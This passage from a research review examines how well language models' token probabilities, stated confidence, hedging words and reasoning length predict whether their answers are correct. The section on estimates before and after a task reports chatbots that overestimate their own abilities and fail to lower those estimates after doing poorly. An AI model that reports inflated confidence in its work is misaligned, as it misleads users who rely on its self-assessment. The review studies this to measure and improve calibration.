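| Salvador Dalí | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Joan Miró | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Pablo Ruiz Picasso | 0.02 | 0.27 |

### Why a token probability is not the probability of being right

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, and false text can be very likely. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false statement in which every word fits the words before it.

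The *Guernica* example also shows the problems of wording and length. The model puts 80% of its probability on Picasso, but no single wording gets more than 48%. Averaging per token removes the penalty on long answers, but it also scores "Salvador Dalí" above the correct answer, "Picasso". This happens because "Dalí" is certain to follow "Salvador", which raises the average.

Averaging doesn't always help in practice either. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares scores from summed and averaged log-probabilities on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Averaging lowered the calibration error from 0.58 to 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B but left it at 0.13 for the small model Phi-2. Asking each model to verify its answer gave a lower error than either method, about 0.33 for DeepSeek and 0.07 for Phi-2.

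Answer-token probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons before answering. If its reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the token "42" in the final answer is almost certain, whether or not the arithmetic was right. Its probability shows little more than that the model copied its conclusion correctly. Any doubt about the calculation would have to show up earlier, in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

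### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with the wording problem. The experimenter samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, adds up the probability in each group, and computes the entropy over the groups. The grouping usually requires another language model. In the *Guernica* example, the entropy over the five wordings is 1.25. Grouping the three versions of Picasso's name leaves probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 and lowers the entropy to 0.64, so about half of the apparent uncertainty was about how to phrase the answer.

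*Generating with Confidence* (2023) tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a trivia question dataset, with an early LLaMA model. With only three samples per question, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for P(True). The best score that used only the text of the answers had an AUROC of 0.82, so most of the benefit was available without token probabilities.

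Semantic entropy gives one score for a whole question, but researchers can score a particular answer by the share of samples that have the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that this sampling-based confidence is remarkably well calibrated in base models, which have only learned to predict text. According to its theory, this should happen when a model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. Step-by-step reasoning makes that division hard to predict, and the calibration did break down when models reasoned first. Grouping answers by meaning also doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently, since the semantic entropy is zero even if all ten samples wrongly name Dalí.

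### Early results and the effect of later training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave lettered multiple-choice questions to Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included five solved examples.

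Calibration depended heavily on how the questions were laid out. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model has to see the options before answering, since it would otherwise divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last lettered option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options seems to have been easier for these models than judging whether any of them was right.

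For open questions, the researchers asked each model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "True", called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially for short answers. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

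Most models that people use are trained further after learning to predict text. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes responses that people rate highly more probable. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.95 into 0.76. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the models' probabilities without destroying the information in them.

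Later studies report conflicting effects of this training on calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks the calibration of base models. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared base and further-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. The further-trained versions had lower calibration error and higher AUROC on every measure, including token probability.

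The studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities of option letters, and *Trained on Tokens* used the meanings of sampled answers. Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, and their prompt asked for reasoning, an answer and a statement of uncertainty in a fixed format. Base models often follow such instructions poorly, which may have put them at a disadvantage in that study.

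### What the reasoning adds

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared scores from the final answer with scores from the whole response, including the reasoning. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems: GSM8K, the simpler SVAMP, and GSMHard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones. They also computed P(True) and a score based on Monte Carlo dropout. For the latter, they kept the written response fixed, switched off random parts of the network on each of several passes, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied:

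disagreement = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of each pass.

Subtracting this from 1 gives the confidence score. The table shows the calibration errors for two of the models.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Whole response | Answer tokens | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
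| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The copying problem is clear in Qwen3-8B, which writes a reasoning trace. The calibration error of its answer tokens equals its share of wrong answers, which is 4.2% on GSM8K and 19.0% on GSMHard. The model must therefore have given its final answers a probability of almost 1, whether they were right or wrong.

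Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower calibration error than using only the answer tokens for nearly every model and set of problems. Ma and colleagues also plotted the running average of token probabilities as Llama-3.1-8B wrote its solutions. At first the curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped, because many responses open with similar phrases. Later the average tended to rise in correct solutions and fall in incorrect ones. This gap came from small differences that added up over many tokens, not from any single token.

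These differences are probably too small to help much in judging an individual answer. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends partly on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error doesn't measure. Giving Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy of 82.4% as the confidence for every GSM8K answer would produce a Brier score of 0.145. The whole-response average got 0.131, only slightly better. For Qwen3-8B the two figures were 0.040 and 0.039.

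Dropout had the lowest calibration error on GSMHard for all five models, but this advantage partly depends on labelled data. Ma and colleagues chose the share of the network to switch off separately for each model and set of problems, using 100 answers they had already marked. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the share from 10% to 15% increased the calibration error on those answers from 0.16 to 0.51. On GSMHard, dropout's Brier score of 0.252 was also worse than the 0.228 that giving every answer a confidence of 35% would have achieved.

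P(True) takes less compute if the question comes straight after the original response, because the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. This reduced the extra tokens to process by 88% on average, and the calibration error was the same or lower in 10 of 15 cases. But the error was much higher for both Llama models on GSMHard.

### Choosing among attempts at the same problem

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, put token probabilities to a different use. They had open reasoning models, including one with 120 billion parameters, attempt each of a set of competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions 4,096 times, and used the probabilities to choose among the attempts. Their token confidence is

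C = −(1/k) × Σ log p(v), summed over the k most likely tokens.

C is high when the model is sure, although the minus sign makes it look like a measure of doubt. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005, the two unlikely ones have large negative logarithms, which raise C to 3.3. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, C is only 1.2.

Averaging over a long trace can hide one very uncertain passage, so Fu and colleagues also averaged C over overlapping stretches of about 2,000 tokens and used the lowest tenth of those averages as a score. Another score used only the last 2,048 tokens. On 30 problems from the 2025 HMMT competition, both scores separated right from wrong traces better than the overall average did. Confidence often dropped sharply around repeated words like "wait" and "however".

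Each answer came from a vote over 512 sampled attempts, with each attempt weighted by its confidence. The most selective version counted only the most confident 10%. The table shows accuracy when confidence was calculated from the end of the trace.

| Model and problems | One attempt | Simple majority | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
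| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

DeepSeek-8B's large gains come almost entirely from excluding the less confident attempts. When the vote included 90% of the attempts, accuracy on HMMT rose only from 69.6% to 69.9%. Selecting by confidence lowers accuracy when a model's most confident attempts share the same mistake. Fu and colleagues call this a key limitation and use it to explain GPT-OSS-120B's losses in accuracy.

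These results are good evidence that token probabilities carry information about correctness, but they come from comparing attempts at the same problem. A user who gets one answer to each of many problems needs a score that is also comparable across problems. A score could work well within one problem but poorly across several, for instance if the model's probabilities are generally lower in geometry than in algebra for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

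### Token probabilities compared with stated confidence

Steyvers and Peters, citing Xiong and colleagues, write that studies consistently find that token likelihoods separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. Tao and colleagues, however, report that confidence expressed in language does better than token probability. The two studies conflict less than they appear to in these summaries.

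Xiong and colleagues tested five models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to law. In separating right answers from wrong ones, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522, which is close to chance. Methods with access to the model's internals weren't much better, at 0.605, and Xiong and colleagues call the gap narrow. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, so many right and wrong answers received the same confidence. Xiong and colleagues point out that the interfaces of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned only text at the time. The comparison therefore can't have included these two models' token probabilities.

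Tao and colleagues tested 80 newer models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They compared the average token probability with two kinds of stated confidence: a number given by the model, and the hedges in its response, which a separate model converted into a score. The hedges predicted correct answers better than either the token probability or the stated number. This result therefore doesn't show that a model's stated number predicts correctness better than its token probabilities. Tao and colleagues also found that the separate model tended to assign high uncertainty to small models' responses that ignored the instructions. Many of those responses were wrong, which made the small models' hedges look more informative than they were.

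Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, compared token scores with numerical stated confidence on the same models. The table gives the AUROCs of both measures for two Qwen3 models, with the 4-billion-parameter model before the slash and the 30-billion-parameter model after it. The first three question sets are multiple-choice and the last two are open.

| Questions | Answer tokens | P(True) | Stated number |
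|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.675 / 0.683 | 0.642 / 0.713 | 0.663 / 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.744 / 0.734 | 0.535 / 0.684 | 0.764 / 0.724 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.505 / 0.508 | 0.497 / 0.510 | 0.548 / 0.565 |
| HotpotQA | 0.586 / 0.596 | 0.733 / 0.702 | 0.642 / 0.664 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.492 / 0.567 | 0.651 / 0.595 | 0.647 / 0.587 |

No score did best on every test. On the open questions, P(True) did best and the answer tokens did worst for both models, as one would expect given the wording and length problems. On multiple-choice questions, the stated number was often within 0.02 of the answer tokens. On MedXpertQA, where the models answered about a fifth to a quarter of the questions correctly, every score was close to chance.

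The prompt can also change which score better predicts a correct answer. When the 30-billion-parameter model had to state a probability for every possible answer instead of only its own, the AUROC of its stated confidence on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.724 to 0.777, compared with 0.734 for its answer-token probabilities. These comparisons are inexact because changing the prompt also changes the model's answers somewhat, but they make it implausible that either kind of score is better in general.

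### Turning a score into a probability

Researchers can recalibrate token scores, like stated confidence, with answers already marked right or wrong. They usually fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where s = log(c / (1 − c)) for a score c, and a and b are the values that best fit the marked answers. Isotonic regression allows a curve of any shape as long as it never falls when the score rises. Ma and colleagues found that about 50 marked answers often brought a large improvement. Hard questions needed fewer, because a small sample of easy ones may contain hardly any confident mistakes.

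The fitted curve depends on the questions used to fit it. For the P(True) scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues obtained a = 0.53 and b = 0.48 on GSM8K, and a = 0.57 and b = −1.74 on GSMHard. A score of 0.95 (s = 2.94) therefore corresponds to an 88% probability of a correct answer on the GSM8K curve, but 48% on the GSMHard curve. Using the GSM8K curve on the harder GSMHard problems would overstate the chance that such an answer is right by 40 percentage points.

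The scores from the answer tokens fail in the same way. On GSMHard, their calibration error was 0.622 before any correction. A scaling fitted on other GSMHard problems reduced it to 0.091, but one fitted on GSM8K reduced it only to 0.539. The GSM8K scaling worked poorly because it uses only the probability of the answer tokens, which barely changed on average, from about 0.99 on GSM8K to 0.97 on the harder GSMHard questions, while the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 35%.

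The scaling fitted on GSMHard made the model underconfident on GSM8K, raising its calibration error from 0.166 to 0.379. Applying one model's curve to another can be even worse. A curve fitted on Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on the same problems to 0.824. That equals Llama's accuracy, so the curve must have given almost every answer a confidence near zero.

Predictors that use more information than a single score can also be unreliable on new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On LAMBADA, where the task is to complete a passage, its predictions were uniformly low and the AUROC was 0.61. When the training also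 included LAMBADA and two other kinds of task, the AUROC on LAMBADA rose to 0.85. But on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which were still new to the model, the broader training changed the predictions from mostly too low to too high.

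## Whether stated confidence agrees with token probabilities

The simplest test of whether a model's stated confidence tracks its token probabilities is to record both for many answers and check whether they rise and fall together.

### An early comparison

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in six models from 2023 or earlier. They used multiple-choice questions from five datasets on common sense, riddles and science. For each question, they computed the option probability of the letter the model chose. A second prompt then showed the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked how certain it was of the answer. Because models tend to favor their own output, this prompt attributed the answer only to "a language model".

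The model chose one of six replies, which Kumar and colleagues converted into numbers from 1.0 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach widely varying numbers to such phrases. The exact numbers don't matter here because the study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how each measure ranks the answers. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives each model's lowest and highest correlation across the five datasets.

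| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training and RLHF | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

The results for the two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, are hard to interpret because both had trouble answering the second prompt. Phi-2 once gave four levels of certainty in one reply. Among the OpenAI models, agreement was higher in those with more training on instructions and human feedback, but these models also differ in other ways, so the training may not be the reason.

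A coarse confidence scale limits how high the correlation can be, so GPT-4's correlation of about 0.4 is less weak than it looks. GPT-4 mostly replied "very certain" or "fairly certain". If it gave only these two replies, with a share p being "very certain", and all the token probabilities differed, the highest possible rank correlation in a large sample would be √(3p(1 − p)). This is 0.87 when the two replies are equally common, but only 0.52 when 90% are "very certain", even if every "very certain" answer has a higher token probability than every "fairly certain" one.

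The correlation also depended on how the second prompt asked for certainty. For the version of GPT-3 with RLHF, the final prompt gave 0.40 on the common-sense questions, while a simpler prompt with a numerical scale gave 0.29. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the final prompt gave 0.26 and the simpler one gave 0.37. Both prompts averaged 0.31 over the five datasets.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

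Stated confidence and token probability can differ for a good reason. In one mismatch, GPT-4 gave the option "School" a probability of 0.99 for the question "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", but then rated that answer "not certain". Both are reasonable, because "School" is clearly the best option but the question doesn't establish where a particular person met their friend.

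Stated confidence that disagrees with token probabilities may still be the better guide to whether an answer is right. Reasoning models are the clearest case, because their final answers often have a probability of almost 1 even when they are wrong. Stated confidence that matched those probabilities would be close to 100% for both right and wrong answers, so it wouldn't help a user find the wrong ones.

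The size of a correlation also leaves accuracy wide open. Suppose token probability has a correlation of a with correctness, and stated confidence has a correlation of r with token probability. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness must then lie between

a × r − √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)) and a × r + √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)).

With a = 0.3 and r = 0.42, the range runs from −0.74 to 0.99, so stated confidence could be much worse or much better than token probability. Even with r = 0.9, it runs from −0.15 to 0.69. These limits apply to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and actual models are unlikely to come near the extremes. Still, a researcher can't infer the accuracy of stated confidence from its agreement with another score.

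Stated confidence can closely match token probabilities and still be inaccurate, since a model can give a wrong answer a high probability. After training, a model's reports may also follow an internal signal rather than its accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy, but in other subjects they followed how consistently the model gave the same answer, which is also high when it repeats a mistake.

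A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, while a researcher using stated confidence to learn how strongly the model favored an answer needs it to match the token probabilities. To find out whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts correctness, researchers have to compare each with correctness directly.

### The same answer after a different prompt

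Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because the probability of an answer depends on all the text before it. An experimenter may ask for an answer and a confidence together but measure the answer's token probability after the question alone, so the two measures come from different prompts.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much the choice of prompt matters when computing an answer's token probability. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short guess and the probability that it was correct, using four question datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. They then kept each guess, its stated probability and its mark as right or wrong unchanged, and computed the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities after several different prompts. The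 AUROC of the stated probabilities was therefore the same for every prompt, at 0.702.

| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both from the user | 0.15 | 0.568 |
| The question, with the model's reply starting "Answer:" | 0.19 | 0.549 |
| A request for a short guess only | 0.56 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and its probability | 0.73 | 0.757 |

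A researcher using the first prompt would conclude that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers much better than token probability does, but would conclude the opposite about the same answers using the original prompt. Changing from the first prompt to the original one moved the AUROC difference between the two scores by an average of 0.189, more than the average starting difference of 0.145. The token score's AUROC improved in all 20 combinations. Since AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked, the prompt must have changed their ranking by token probability rather than just raising all the probabilities.

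Calibration error was just as sensitive. The difference between the two scores changed by 0.287, compared with an average difference of 0.304 at the start. Token probabilities were mostly below the models' accuracy after the bare question, and above it in every combination after the original prompt. The original prompt therefore tended to improve calibration where a model answered most questions correctly and worsen it where it didn't. On each of the two measures, the better of the two scores changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear changes.

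The request for a confidence had little to do with the change in order. When Kim and Kang built up the original prompt step by step, the instruction to give only a short guess raised the AUROC by 0.109, while the request for a probability lowered it by 0.002. These figures depend somewhat on which step came first, but the instruction had a large effect either way. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so they give a one-word answer a low probability as an opening, even if they would consistently give the same answer within a sentence.

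The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models. It was smaller when the models had to answer with the letter of a listed option, and in that format, which score had the higher AUROC never changed. Kumar and colleagues used lettered options and measured each probability in the prompt that produced the answer, so this problem probably affects their correlations less. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering.

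### Whose answer, and which tokens

A comparison also goes wrong if the two scores describe different answers. A researcher might ask a model how confident it is in its own answer but compute the token probability of the dataset's correct answer. When Kim and Kang did this on purpose, the average token probability in the original prompt fell from 0.73 to 0.27, but its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The improvement is misleading because the score uses the answer key, which a user doesn't have, and a model that gives the correct answer a high probability has usually written that answer.

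Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating and how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted answers from elsewhere into the models' replies and let the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the models gave the dataset's main form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, the average gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was half as large, at under 6 points. The models gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22% of these pairs and equal confidence in 46%.

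When the models had answered a question wrongly, they also gave their own answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Kim and Kang never told the models who had written an answer, so the models may have found their own answers more plausible. Attributing the answer to "a language model", as Kumar and colleagues did, wouldn't remove a preference based on plausibility.

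Other choices made less difference to which score looked better, though some still mattered:

| Choice | Change in calibration-error difference | Change in AUROC difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Exact wording required for a correct mark | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| First token only, instead of all tokens | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Method of computing calibration error | 0.005 to 0.027 | not applicable |

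The last three rows use token probabilities measured after the bare question. With the original prompt, stricter marking changed the difference in calibration error by only 0.005, because both scores were already above the models' accuracy and stricter marking widened both gaps by similar amounts.

Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve earlier studies that compared stated confidence with a probability-based score. Some measured the probability-based score in a prompt that asked for confidence, others used a prompt that didn't, and several didn't fully describe their method. Not all of the studies used token probabilities. Tian and colleagues, whose 2023 study favored stated confidence, had no access to them and instead counted how often an answer appeared in ten samples. Ni and colleagues, who in 2024 found token probability better on less common questions, averaged the log probabilities of the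 answer's tokens.

A fair comparison therefore has to fix several things before anyone sees the results:

- the prompt and settings that produce the answer
- the answer itself, which must be the same for the stated confidence, the token probability and the mark as right or wrong
- the complete text that precedes the answer when the researcher measures its probability
- the rule for combining several tokens into one score
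- the rule for marking an answer correct
- the measures, which should include both AUROC and calibration error, with a margin of uncertainty for the difference.

Kim and Kang recommend measuring token probability in the prompt where the score will be used, because no prompt is neutral. An application that decides whether to show an answer, for example, should use the probability from the prompt that produced that answer. The choice of prompt still matters after recalibration. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one prompt and applied it to the same answers in the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 combinations.

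### Whether hedges follow output consistency

Token probabilities are often unavailable for closed models, so several newer studies compare a model's wording with its output consistency instead. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a common version of this test. The experimenter samples many answers and measures how rarely they contradict a given claim. A second language model rates how confident the claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The agreement for that claim is

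1 − |how confident it sounds − consistency|.

The overall score averages agreement over all levels of consistency, weighting each level equally. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its consistency, but such a model can score higher. A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, because its agreement equals its consistency, which averages 0.5 over a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds half certain would score 0.75. The scores of current models are therefore poor, but they don't show how much the wording changes when consistency does.

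The test also assumes that a model uses hedges as people do. A model might write "perhaps" whenever its answers are 90% consistent and "probably" whenever they are 60% consistent. People would misread these words unless they knew the model's habits. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences in which the model used it, and they treated the absence of a hedge as a separate category.

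If a hedge has a stable meaning, the average consistency of sentences containing it on one set of questions should predict the consistency of new sentences containing it. These predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase could accompany very consistent answers in one subject and much less consistent ones in another.

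A model can have low error without hedging well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error both within a dataset and across datasets, but its hedges differed very little from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the hedges' average consistency was only about 8% of the mean. If the mean were 0.85, most hedges would lie within about 0.07 of it. When every phrase goes with nearly the same consistency, the consistency behind a phrase is easy to predict, but the choice of phrase gives the user almost no information.

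Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when unhedged sentences were excluded. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Much of the consistency therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A user of these models can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but not much from whether the hedge is "likely" or "perhaps".

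Liu and Cohan use "intrinsic confidence" to mean the consistency of a model's outputs, which can differ from the token probability of its answer. Their results are evidence that hedges don't reliably follow consistency, but they can't show whether hedges follow token probabilities or how often hedged answers are wrong.

### Wording inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models make the comparison harder because a long trace contains many statements with different degrees of certainty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) divided traces into steps, had a language model rate how confident each step sounded, and compared the ratings with three estimates of internal confidence.

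The first estimate combines token probabilities across steps, using the model's final-layer activations to measure how relevant earlier steps are. The second averages Fu and colleagues' token confidence over each step. For the third, the model continues the trace ten times from the same point, and a judge counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step. The table shows averages for two open models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions.

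| Model and questions | Accuracy | Wording | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On HLE, the confidence expressed in DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording was within 0.05 of all three estimates on average, yet the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Comparing this confidence with accuracy is inexact, because a trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer. Even so, a reader who judged the answers by the tone of the reasoning would be badly misled.

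On the same questions, QwQ-32B's wording was only slightly too cautious compared with the token-based estimate, by 0.06, but was too cautious by 0.28 compared with the estimate that uses hidden states. Gani and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful with results that rest on a single estimate.

The scale of the token-based estimate is also partly arbitrary, because token confidence has no upper limit. Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1 to get a number between 0 and 1. If they divided by 10, every uncapped value would be a fifth lower, and wording that now seems too cautious might seem too confident. Rank correlations between wording and the estimate would avoid this problem, except among the capped values.

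The study covered seven models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Training models to reason didn't by itself bring the confidence in their wording closer to their internal estimates, and prompts that had improved agreement in other models mostly didn't help in reasoning models.

### Estimates before and after a task

These comparisons all look at confidence in an answer or a statement. Asking a model for its confidence before and after a task is another way to test whether that confidence draws on what happens during the task. Someone who expects to do well in a quiz and then struggles with half of the questions should lower their estimate, even if nobody tells them the right answers.

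In a 2025 study in the journal *Memory & Cognition*, Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. The study ran for two years and included trivia questions, predictions of events and image recognition games, according to iHLS's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Often Overestimate Their Own Abilities*. The chatbots regularly overestimated themselves, and unlike people they often failed to correct their estimates after the task. Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* (2025) also describes this overestimation.

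This failure fits the idea that models make little use of signals that arise while they answer when they later state their confidence. If the chatbots had given their wrong answers low probabilities, using those probabilities should have improved their later estimates. But the study compared estimates with performance, not with token probabilities. The chatbots may have given their wrong answers high probabilities, and then estimates based on them would have stayed too high. The chatbots date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

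In Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*, Oppenheimer points out that people can take another person's frown or slow answer as a sign of doubt. A chatbot gives its users fewer such cues, so they depend more on the confidence it states, which makes overconfident reports a particular problem.

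## Length of reasoning as a sign of doubt

People who take a long time to answer are often unsure, and users of a reasoning model can look for a similar sign of doubt in the length of its trace. Devic and colleagues tested whether long traces go with wrong answers, and compared trace length with the confidence that the same models state. Their experiments are the closest counterpart in language models to research on human response times.

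### Trace length and stated confidence on the same questions

Devic and colleagues tested six open reasoning models, four with about 32 billion parameters and two with about 7 billion, all derived from the Qwen2.5 family. Five learned to reason by imitating traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, Skywork-OR1, was first trained the same way, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The researchers also tested two Qwen2.5 chat models with no reasoning training.

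The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Eight are multiple-choice, mostly about medicine and science, and two consist of short factual questions. In Folktexts, one of the multiple-choice sets, the model gets census details such as a person's age and education and has to say whether their income is above a threshold. The researchers prompted each model in three ways, to give a confidence class, a number from 0 to 100, or five guesses with a confidence for each. They then scored each answer by the number of tokens in its trace, ranking shorter traces higher.

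The table shows AUROCs for the 32-billion-parameter models with the number prompt, averaged over the ten datasets. The last column gives the AUROC for the sum of the two scores.

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (no reasoning training) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
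| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

Averaged over the four reasoning models, the AUROC of trace length was 0.02 lower than that of stated confidence with this prompt and with the five-guess prompt, and 0.04 higher when the models chose a confidence class. Trace length therefore does about as well as asking the model, and it doesn't depend on how the request for confidence is worded. It also works without such a request. For OpenThinker2, its AUROC was 0.735 when the prompt requested only an answer, compared with 0.738 when the prompt also asked for confidence.

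Stated confidence and trace length were only loosely correlated, so each contains information that the other lacks. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, the sum of the two was the best of the three scores in about 110 of the 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Most of the exceptions were on Folktexts and one of the factual datasets. For Skywork-OR1 on Folktexts, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.728, trace length 0.564, and their sum 0.691. People with the same age and education can have very different incomes, so more reasoning can't settle a question about one person's income. A model may therefore stop reasoning early and state a low confidence.

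### Whether the signal depends on reasoning training

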